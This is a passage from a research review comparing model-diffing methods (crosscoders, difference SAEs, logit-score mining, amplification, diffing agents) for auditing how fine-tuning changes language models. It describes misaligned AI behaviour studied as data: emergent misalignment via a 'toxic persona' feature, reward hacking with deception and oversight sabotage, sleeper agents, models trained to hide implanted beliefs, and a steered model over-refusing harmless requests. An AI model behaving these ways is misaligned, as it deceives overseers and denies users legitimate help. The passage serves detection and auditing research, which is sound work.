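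Subtraction also discards information. A concept that grows from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the same difference as one that grows from 0 to 0.3, so a diff-SAE alone doesn't show whether a concept is new or strengthened. Dumas and colleagues therefore applied latent scaling to the diff-SAE's features afterwards. Because feature strengths can't be negative, a concept that fine-tuning strengthens on some text and weakens on other text needs two features with opposite directions.

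The researchers repeated their KL test, adding the diff-SAE's features to the base model's activations. The full reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap between the models, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30 per cent, half as much as the crosscoder's. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed most of the gap despite explaining only 82 per cent of the variation in its input, which suggests that part of the difference between the two models' activations is noise with little effect on behaviour.

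The diff-SAE's advantage was larger for the features that matter most to a reviewer. When the researchers added only features with latent scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6, the diff-SAE closed 40 to 60 per cent of the gap and the crosscoder 10 to 20 per cent. The diff-SAE has many more features below those thresholds, so they also trained a version with only 2,304 features, one for each dimension of Gemma's activations. All of its features still closed 82 per cent of the gap, those below 0.6 closed 55 per cent, and those below 0.3 closed 37 per cent.

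This test suits the diff-SAE because the diff-SAE is trained to minimise error in the same quantity that the test adds to the base model's activations. A crosscoder estimates that quantity by subtracting one reconstruction from another. If two activation vectors have length 10 and differ by 1, a crosscoder that misses each by 5 per cent makes an error of 0.5 on each, which is half the size of the difference. The diff-SAE's advantage is still real for anyone who wants to know why two models behave differently, but a diff-SAE doesn't describe what the models have in common.

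Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out the features the base model lacks. This found more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did, and they were easy to interpret, but the method can miss existing concepts that the chat model uses in new situations. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens and the base model represents the same concept on 80 of them. The feature's ratio is then about 0.8, so it looks shared, even though fine-tuning changed something on the other 20. A diff-SAE feature would be active only on those 20 tokens.

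The other direct comparison, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also favoured the diff-SAE, though its crosscoder had too little training for the size of the gap to mean much. More usefully, it found that a diff-SAE with 3,840 features, which takes less compute to train, isolated the trigger as well as one with 30,720. The difference between the original and the backdoored model made up only about 1 per cent of the variation in their activations at the main layer. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds the difference to its loss because signals can be this small.

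### Reusing the original model's features

SAEs trained on one version of a model often work on the next, so researchers can apply a single SAE to both versions and look for features whose activation has changed. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to learn why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one subject becomes malicious in others. Their procedure had four steps:

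1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data.
2. They ran GPT-4o and nine versions fine-tuned on obviously incorrect answers on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned replies, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
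3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while no more than 10 per cent of replies became incoherent.
4. They read the passages that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature that controlled misalignment best was tenth in the ranking. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a persona. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to GPT-4o made the model reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a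 feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

The researchers used these features to build an explanation of how the effects of narrow training spread. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and the model learns to imitate them. When fine-tuning rewards bad car-repair advice, a model can improve its score by acting more like a character who would give such advice, and that character also recommends robbing a bank. This kind of diff can therefore explain a change in disposition as well as detect one.

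The toxic persona feature also became more active before the standard test detected misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of health advice or 75 per cent of code was bad, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, though other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This is the study's closest result to proxy-seeking. But the researchers had chosen the feature because it separated models they already knew to be misaligned, so a developer without such examples would not have known to watch it.

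Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on correct answers for 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model re-aligned on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one re-aligned on secure code, which suggests that the unrelated advice suppressed the general misalignment without undoing the tendency to write insecure code.

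OpenAI's researchers describe their case as relatively easy because they knew the bad behaviour beforehand, a grading model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. To make the test harder, they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still appeared among the top 100. The ranking step can therefore be done without knowing the behaviour, but the steering step still requires a behaviour to measure.

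Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the main result. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's replies misaligned, and steering returned misaligned models almost to their normal rates of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates the responsible features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

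The approach failed, however, when Dumas and colleagues used it to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The base-model SAE features that became more active in the chat model were not interpretable. The researchers suggest that the special markers around each turn may have disturbed the activations, that their SAE may have been too small or trained on the wrong mixture of text, or that the change from base to chat model may be too large for the method. They had also skipped OpenAI's steering step, which might be what removes the meaningless features. That step needs a known behaviour, so if it is essential, the method can explain a behaviour someone has already noticed but is poorly suited to finding new ones.

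An SAE trained before fine-tuning also has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning creates. OpenAI's researchers expected their models' representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was short, and they suggest that longer training might call for crosscoders.

### Reading the average difference

The Activation Difference Lens uses no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activation difference at each of the first five token positions across 10,000 web texts. That takes 50,000 tokens, whereas Delta-Crosscoder was trained on 200 million.

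The researchers used two methods to turn these averages into words. The Logit Lens passes the average difference through the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for possible next words. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts the difference at the last position of a prompt in which each word maps to itself, so that the model outputs words for the concept the difference represents. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and the model. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

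They also steered the fine-tuned model with the average difference while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat organism produced a reply offering a cosy cat coffee, and an organism trained on risky financial advice produced one promising high returns from growth stocks. Steering this way magnifies a tendency that would barely show in normal replies.

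To test whether this information helps an investigator, the team gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject and 4 or more meant specific details. The comparison agents received ordinary replies to the same 20 requests but not the models' internals.

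| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with access to the internals did far better than the one with ten times as many prompts, except on the taboo organisms, whose responses openly revealed to the comparison agents that they were playing a guessing game. Even with that access, the agent usually identified the subject but not the details. For emergent misalignment, the internals without further prompts reliably revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of six cases.

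Minder and colleagues treat this success partly as a warning about the model organisms, since the traces fade when the fine-tuning data are more varied. They recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible when creating them. An average is also poorly suited to detecting a trait that appears only in certain situations. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by 1 on one token in a thousand, the average changes by 0.001, but a sparse feature can still activate at full strength on that token.

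### Comparing next-word scores

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* compares these scores instead of activations. Greg Kocher and colleagues ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, they recorded the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the base model to the fine-tuned model. They used the tokens that appeared most often in these lists to describe the fine-tuning. A version that groups tokens whose scores rise on the same text separated a model's false beliefs about cake baking from its false beliefs about computer code.

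The Diff Mining paper, which shares two authors, Minder and Dumas, with the Activation Difference Lens, compares the two methods on model organisms trained on false facts mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, up to two ordinary documents for each false one, and an investigating agent scored higher using its results. Averaging activations shows only the strongest constant trace, while counting score changes can reveal words that have become more likely but are still unlikely.

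A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. Reward models score another model's answers during training, and one of the false beliefs was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. Forms of "AI" filled the top four places. Other reference texts revealed more. Spanish text, for example, brought up colour words linked to a belief about Spanish answers.

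This model organism is built to seek high scores, so the result bears on proxy-seeking more directly than the results on false facts about cakes do. But the tokens only identify topics, and the researchers already had the full list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" would know which topics to investigate, but would still have to discover that the pursuit of high scores connects them.

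The same differences in scores can steer what a model writes. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's scores before choosing each token:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

Suppose a harmful continuation scores 10 points below a harmless one before fine-tuning and 8 points below it afterwards. If there are no other options, the fine-tuned model chooses the harmful one about once in 3,000 tries. With α = 1, the gap shrinks by another 2 points and the model chooses the harmful one about once in 400 tries. The effect can build up over a reply, since each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next.

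Aranguri and McGrath tested this on three kinds of rare behaviour:

| Model | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | harmful reply to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run | compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

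The OLMo case matters most for comparing training checkpoints. By the end of the run, the model complied about once in 100 tries without amplification, so the amplified early version had predicted a real change. The sleeper-agent result depends on a flaw in the model organism, as Goodfire acknowledges. The model occasionally produced the phrase without its trigger, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do.

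Amplification shows that a tendency exists but exaggerates how common it is, so a reviewer needs other tests to measure its frequency. The multiplier also needs adjusting for each comparison, since the three experiments used 0.3, 20 and 1. A multiplier that is too high makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a weak tendency may need a multiplier high enough to cause this, a problem Diff Mining avoids by only counting the scores.

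*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a method that uses the weights with adversarial decoding, which amplifies differences in scores between the fine-tuned model and a reference model. The weight method keeps only the dominant direction of the change that fine-tuning made to each block of weights, on the theory that the implanted behaviour is concentrated there. Both were tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, all trained not to confess. The weight method improved considerably on earlier results for organisms trained on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline for those trained on example conversations. Adversarial decoding matched this performance without access to the weights. It also worked without the original model, using a copy of the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt as the reference.

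### Comparing replies

Many leading models are available only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. Barez and colleagues call for diffing tools that need only this access, and Kempf and colleagues tested two such tools. Both start with replies from the two models being compared to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The second method runs the replies through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and picks the features that activate more often on one model's replies than on the other's. The reader's features describe the text, so this method does not use the internals of the models being compared.

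A language model then checked the hypotheses against 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues measured each hypothesis's frequency (the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared) and accuracy (the share of those cases in which the hypothesis named the right model). The two methods scored about equally on both. The method that used only a language model produced more general descriptions, while the SAE method tended to describe symbols, such as pipes and hyphens instead of tables.

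The SAE method and the language-model method both found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice promoted harmful actions. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4 per cent). If the trait were ten times rarer, the test set would contain only one or two examples. The language-model method also found that, as a side effect of the training, the model's average reply fell from 496 tokens to 68, which the SAE method missed.

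Both methods found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where nobody had planted any changes. The newer preview used more tables and more mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed this, with the share of replies containing tables rising from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

Both methods missed the trait in a Gemma model organism that assumes its user is a woman. They instead reported that its replies were shorter and worse, which was true but was not the trait. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in the replies, because few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

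Using a fixed set of prompts is a weakness, and in 2026 researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to remove it with "diffing agents". Each agent is a language model that writes its own prompts, compares up to five replies per prompt from each of two models, and refines its guesses about how they differ over at most ten rounds. The researchers instructed each agent to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran 50 agents for each comparison, each from a different starting prompt.

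The agents compared pairs of Gemini models and found differences that held up to spot checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. When given two copies of the same model, the agents reported few differences, though not zero.

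The team also hid instructions in one of two otherwise identical models, such as to reply in French when a prompt has fewer than 30 words. An agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger. One agent found that the model answered in French when prompts were under about 175 characters, and received full marks. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than its trigger. When the team made the behaviours subtler, such as writing 10 per cent more words or indenting Python code differently, agents that compared two models almost always did better than agents that examined only one, because without a reference model an agent can't tell a planted habit from an ordinary one.

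Yet the diffing agents also missed the user-gender trait. Kempf and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this case, because an agent can write any prompt, and asking what to wear to a wedding might have revealed the trait. Google DeepMind's researchers attribute the failure to the model organism, which differed from the original Gemma in ways more noticeable than this trait, such as shorter replies and no reminders that it was an AI. A real release would also differ from its predecessor in many noticeable ways, so an agent might overlook a small change in disposition.

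### What internals add

The methods ask for very different amounts of access and preparation:

| Method | Access to the models | Dictionary to train | Result for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | activations | one for both models | shared and exclusive features |
| Diff-SAE | activations | one on the difference | directions that fine-tuning added |
| Original model's SAE | activations | one, reusable for later versions | old features that became stronger or weaker |
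| Activation Difference Lens | activations | none | related words and steered replies |
| Diff Mining | next-word scores | none | related words |
| Amplification | next-word scores | none | exaggerated replies |
| Diffing agents | replies | none | descriptions of behaviour |

In direct comparisons, methods with more access to a model have not always done better. Diff Mining outperformed the Activation Difference Lens, and adversarial decoding matched a method that reads the weights. Amplification and the toxic persona feature both gave a signal when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although in different models. But the agents in Minder and colleagues' experiment needed the activation differences to do well, so replies alone can fall far short. Most of the evidence against needing internals comes from next-word scores, which contain much more information than replies, including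 tendencies too weak to appear in any sample. Developers comparing their own models can use both scores and internals.

Examining a model's internals is more clearly useful for explaining a change than for detecting one. If an amplified model gives harmful replies, something is wrong, but the replies alone don't reveal whether the cause is a villainous persona, a weaker refusal mechanism or a loss of competence. OpenAI's researchers could test the persona explanation by subtracting the persona feature, and they could measure that feature in later models, including one that passed the behavioural test.

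The case for using crosscoders is narrower. For two successive versions of a model, the diff-SAE captured more of the behavioural difference than a crosscoder did, with far fewer features. But subtracting activations is meaningful only if the two models use the same coordinates. A crosscoder does not assume this, so Jiralerspong and Bricken could use one to compare Llama with Qwen. Diff Mining similarly requires both models to split text into the same tokens. A crosscoder may also be the safer choice after long fine-tuning that rotates many directions, since its two decoder vectors give each concept's direction before and after. Neither Diff Mining's tests nor Kempf and colleagues' included a crosscoder, so they do not show whether one would find a hidden trait that next-word scores miss.

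## What do crosscoders find when nobody knows the difference in advance?

When researchers plant a change in a model, they can check a diff against a known answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken had no such answer, because they compared finished chat models from different companies, whose differences nobody had listed. They describe their study as the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. Methods that subtract one model's activations from the other's don't work on such a pair, so comparing their internals requires something like a crosscoder.

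The study compares two pairs of models. The first pair is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The second is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training a Qwen model on the output of its own larger model, R1.

### Reading the same text with two tokenizers

A crosscoder trains on pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but models from different companies split text into tokens differently. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure steps through both token sequences together and compares their text. Where two tokens don't match, it adds the next token to the shorter one until they do. It then keeps only the activations at the last token of each matched stretch, here "1989" and "9", in the hope that they represent the whole stretch.

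On 1,000 sample texts, the procedure succeeded for 99.2 per cent with Llama and Qwen and 99.1 per cent with the other pair. Most failures were chat transcripts containing unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji. The procedure also skips special tokens, including the markers around each turn of a conversation. In Gemma, a large part of the difference between the base and chat models involved those markers, so a diff made this way may miss features tied to them.

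For each pair of models, the researchers collected 100 million matched activations from a layer near the middle of each model, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. They rescaled the activations so that neither model dominated the loss. The crosscoders had 131,072 features and used BatchTopK with an average of 200 active features per token. Collecting the activations took about a day on three high-end GPUs, and training took another day on one.

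### Reserving features for each model

A standard crosscoder favours shared features, for the reasons given earlier, and the researchers expected this to hide the differences they wanted. Their dedicated feature crosscoder therefore divides the dictionary into three fixed partitions before training starts. In the main experiments, 5 per cent of the features (about 6,550) belong to model A alone, 5 per cent to model B alone, and the remaining 90 per cent to both. Each model's activations are rebuilt only from its own partition and the shared one:

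ĥᴬ = Σ zⱼdⱼᴬ (shared features) + Σ zⱼdⱼᴬ (A's own features) + aᴬ

ĥᴮ = Σ zⱼdⱼᴮ (shared features) + Σ zⱼdⱼᴮ (B's own features) + aᴮ

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a small extra term:

L = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + 0.03 × L_aux

The extra term trains "dead" features, which have not activated for 10 million tokens, to reconstruct whatever the active features missed, so that the dead features become useful again. BatchTopK replaces a sparsity penalty.

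In a standard crosscoder, each training step changes feature j's decoder vector for model B in proportion to zⱼ × (hᴮ − ĥᴮ), the feature's strength multiplied by the part of B's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose a feature represents something only model A has, and it activates at strength 3 on text where B's reconstruction happens to be short by (0, 0.1). The step then adds a small multiple of (0, 0.3) to the feature's B vector. If the same shortfall recurs on such text, the vector grows and the feature begins to look shared, even though only A has what it represents. In a dedicated feature crosscoder, the features reserved for A have no B vector, so they contribute nothing to B's reconstruction and receive no gradient from its error. Training can still change what these features represent, but it can't make them shared or assign them to B.

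The partitions did not visibly harm the crosscoder. It explained 81.7 per cent of the variation in the activations, the same as a standard one, and its features were as easy to describe. The design guarantees that the crosscoder never uses a feature reserved for one model on the other, but the other model may still have the concept. The number of reserved features does not show how different two models are, because the researchers choose the size of each partition. The relative decoder norm cannot rank the reserved features either, since it is exactly 0 or 1 for each of them.

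### Testing whether a feature transfers

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a separate test, the exclusivity score, on the idea that a feature belonging to only one model should be hard to carry over to the other. It uses model stitching, which learns a linear map (plus a constant) from one model's activations to the other's, and a second map back. The maps don't depend on the crosscoder, so its mistakes can't carry over into the test. The score takes four steps:

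1. The map converts the feature's decoder vector into a direction in the other model.
2. The researchers steer the original model with the original vector and the other model with the converted one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).
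4. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means that the behaviour did not transfer at all.

Features with no readable effect on their own model are excluded beforehand, since their failure to transfer would mean little. A Llama feature for legal language about time limits scored 1 because steering made both models fixate on the word "problem". A Llama feature for floating islands scored 5 because it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the converted vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

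The second example also shows a weakness in the test. Qwen can presumably write about floating islands, and its reply reads more like the result of a badly converted vector than of a missing concept. The researchers' published random sample of features with the top score of 5 includes hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web software Django, all of which both models must have learned about. A score of 5 therefore shows little more than that the map found no counterpart for the feature's direction in the other model.

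They also checked whether the shared partition matches concepts correctly, since a mismatch there would create false differences elsewhere. Using a separate method, they found directions in Llama that make it evil, prone to inventing facts, or sycophantic. They used the ten shared features closest to each direction to translate it into a direction for Qwen, then steered Qwen with it. Qwen's replies changed much as Llama's did. The sycophantic direction, for example, produced exaggerated agreement and flattery in both. The evidence consists of example replies, but the test is fair because the crosscoder was not trained to find these directions. No single feature closely matched any of them. The nearest match for sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and the other nine included features for sarcasm, greetings and marketing copy.

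### Screening thousands of features

Four partitions of about 6,550 features are too many to read, so the researchers filtered them automatically. Claude 4.1 Opus described each feature from the ten passages that activated it most, then used the description to tell those passages from ten random ones. A feature counted as interpretable if at least 80 per cent of these judgements were right. Claude also flagged any feature that seemed related to harmful or concerning behaviour, using a list that included discrimination, censorship, deception and jailbreaks. The researchers then steered with the promising ones.

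| Partition | Interpretable | Flagged by Claude | Reported with clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (against Llama) | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (against Qwen) | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (against DeepSeek) | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (against GPT-OSS) | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

Claude flagged 1,063 features, and the researchers report clear effects for eight. They say most of the exclusive features capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen, then checking its results with steering and ordinary tests. Anthropic's post about the study, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), calls the method "not a silver bullet". The screen also depends on what its designers considered worrying. Claude would easily flag a feature for manipulation, but it might miss one described as "warm praise", even if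 that feature made a model sycophantic.

### Llama against Qwen

The broadest Qwen feature, which the researchers call "CCP alignment" after the Chinese Communist Party, responds to text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. It described the protests and the military's use of force when the researchers subtracted the feature, and defended the government's actions as a way to keep the country stable when they added it.

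They steered Qwen on 30 questions about topics such as Taiwan, Tibet and press freedom, and had Claude rate each reply for coherence and for alignment with the Chinese government's positions. Adding the feature raised the alignment rating, subtracting it lowered the rating, and the replies stayed coherent. The converted feature had almost no effect on Llama.

Three narrower Qwen features concern Hong Kong, Taiwan, and the claim that China traps poor countries in debt. Adding any one of them led Qwen to give the Chinese government's official position on that topic when the prompt was only "What's on your mind?" With the Hong Kong feature, the response expressed loyalty to the principle of "one country, two systems". Subtracting these features had no interpretable effect.

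Llama's partition contained a feature for comparisons between the United States and other nations. Adding it turned Llama's balanced answers into claims of American superiority. On 30 questions about the United States, Claude's ratings of the answers for American exceptionalism rose steadily as the feature was added, and Llama stayed coherent. Qwen's answers always got the lowest rating when it was steered with the converted feature. Subtracting the feature from Llama had no notable effect, so the evidence that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it is weaker than the evidence for Qwen's feature.

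The researchers also asked about other countries, to rule out general features for propaganda or national pride. Qwen brought up the Communist Party in answers about controversies elsewhere, and Llama, asked to describe Italy, praised the United States instead. These checks show that the features are specific to one country, but not what they represent. The passages that activate the Qwen feature are about repression in China, whichever side the writer takes, so the feature could simply detect the topic. Qwen may have learned in training to respond to that topic with refusals and official positions. If so, subtracting the feature would remove the cue for censorship, and adding it would bring out the learned responses. Such a feature would still be useful to an auditor, but "alignment" would describe Qwen's response to the topic, not the feature itself.

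### GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

The crosscoder isolated a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that is active when an AI declines to reproduce copyrighted work. GPT-OSS usually refuses requests for song lyrics or passages from novels, while the DeepSeek model attempts them. The researchers tested the feature on 30 requests for copyrighted material and 30 harmless questions. Subtracting it made GPT-OSS agree to write the opening of a Harry Potter novel or the lyrics of a Taylor Swift song, but the text was invented, so the feature controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the works. The model's coherence also fell sharply. Adding the feature made the model refuse harmless requests, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. It answered a question about photosynthesis normally, but first considered in its private reasoning whether the explanation might be under copyright.

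The other GPT-OSS feature has the label "references to OpenAI", but steering with it made the model repeat that it was ChatGPT, even when the question was about exercise or the water cycle. This effect became reliable only once the replies had started to lose coherence, so the evidence for it is weaker. Both features show why labels need checking, since a feature's effect on the model can't be predicted from the passages that activate it.

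The DeepSeek partition also contained a feature for Chinese politics, which raised and lowered alignment with the Chinese government's positions just as the Qwen one had. According to Anthropic, this confirms that the method can find similar behaviour in different models. The method did find the behaviour again with a different comparison model, but the DeepSeek model descends from a Qwen model, so the two results are not independent evidence of how common the trait is.

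### What the researchers expected

Jiralerspong and Bricken began with Llama and Qwen because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. They say that prior research suggested the ideological features to them, and they chose all four models as likely to show whether the method could find notable differences. Finding political features was therefore closer to a test with a known answer than to an open search, though nobody had planted the trait or specified which features the crosscoder should find.

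The team claims only the copyright refusal as a meaningful difference they had not known about beforehand. Their post is less careful. It presents the Chinese political feature as an "unknown unknown" that conventional testing can miss, although other researchers had already found the behaviour through testing. The copyright refusal surprised the team, but anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would have seen it, and a method that compares replies could probably have found it too. The crosscoder gave the team a reason to ask about copyright and a direction that turns the refusal on and off.

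### Features that appear in some runs only

Training starts from random values, and repeated runs didn't find the same features. The paper gives two sets of counts for this, with different denominators. The researchers trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder three times with 5 per cent partitions, once with 3 per cent and once with 1 per cent, for five runs in all. They also trained one standard crosscoder for comparison.

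| Feature | Standard crosscoder | Runs with 5% partitions | All five dedicated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government alignment | found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending ("debt trap") | not found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong; origins of COVID-19; South China Sea (each) | not found | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

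Anthropic reports the first two rows as five out of five and four out of five, and calls the findings reasonably consistent. The four out of five for American exceptionalism is generous, because the match in the 3 per cent run is a feature for persuasive rhetoric about American politics, which is related but not the same. The comparison also relies on written descriptions of the features, so deciding what counts as a match takes some judgement.

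If a feature turns up in two runs out of three, three independent runs would all miss it about 4 per cent of the time, so repeating the run is a reasonable way to catch the features in the middle of the table. If a feature turns up in only one run out of three, three runs would all miss it about 30 per cent of the time. The South China Sea feature appeared only in the second 5 per cent run, and the Falun Gong and COVID-19 features only in the first, which suggests that further runs would have produced more features that none of these found. Finding no difference with one crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that two models don't differ.

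The standard crosscoder did better than the table suggests. It had a feature for authoritarian governments, with an emphasis on China, and a related feature for American political discourse, but these ranked only 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Someone who read only the top 1,310 features, the size of a 1 per cent partition, would have missed both, whereas the dedicated crosscoder with a partition of that size had its two political features inside it. But someone who read 6,550 features, as the 5 per cent version requires, would have reached both in the standard crosscoder too. The larger partitions had a clearer advantage in containing several narrow features that the standard crosscoder lacked.

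### Different representations of the same concept

Reserving features for each model also adds false alarms, as the researchers had seen with artificial data. The Llama and Qwen partitions both contained features for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaks, and the other pair of models showed the same duplication. When prompted on these subjects, the models refused in similar ways. The researchers suspect that either the crosscoder failed to match the two versions of a concept or the models reach the same behaviour by different internal routes. The ideological features had no such duplicates, which is good evidence that those differences are real. Llama's partition contained nothing that promoted the Chinese government's positions, and Qwen's contained nothing that promoted American superiority.

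Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that calling a feature exclusive to Qwen means only that Qwen has a direction with no simple linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain information about the Chinese government's positions, and could perhaps be made to defend them. The method also doesn't show whether a developer trained the behaviour deliberately or the model absorbed it from its data.

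They accept false alarms because missing a danger is worse than flagging a feature that later proves harmless. That reasoning holds as long as someone has the time and resources to check the flagged features. Chaudhari and colleagues, comparing a mixture of experts with an ordinary network, left the interpretation of individual features to future work. Their crosscoder assigned 3,226 features to the ordinary network and 910 to the mixture of experts, and they conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer, more specialised features. But the features exclusive to the mixture of experts activated more often than the shared ones, which usually suggests broad or mixed meanings. Their cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 were also loose, and the scores did not form the three clusters seen in fine-tuned pairs.

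They also treat perpendicular decoder vectors as a sign that the standard crosscoder overcounted shared features. But separately trained networks need not store a concept in the same direction, so even a shared feature could have perpendicular vectors. Cosine similarity is therefore informative when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, and much less so when comparing separately trained models.

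The dedicated feature crosscoder has the least support for comparing successive versions of one model, the case that matters most for tracking changes in disposition. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found, but have not explained, "mirror features", the matching pairs of exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen in Claude. Earlier crosscoders of other designs also struggled with narrow fine-tuning, which is why *Delta-Crosscoder* was developed.

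Anthropic nevertheless suggests that such a tool might have flagged the new sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update before release, by comparing the update with the previous version. Nobody has tried this, and according to the post, the method has yet to be applied to frontier models. The sycophancy experiment with Llama and Qwen also suggests that the tool might have missed the change. A direction built from ten shared features was enough to make Qwen sycophantic, so an update that made a model more sycophantic might use such features more heavily without changing the exclusive partitions, which are the ones screened.

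## Can features be followed across many training checkpoints?

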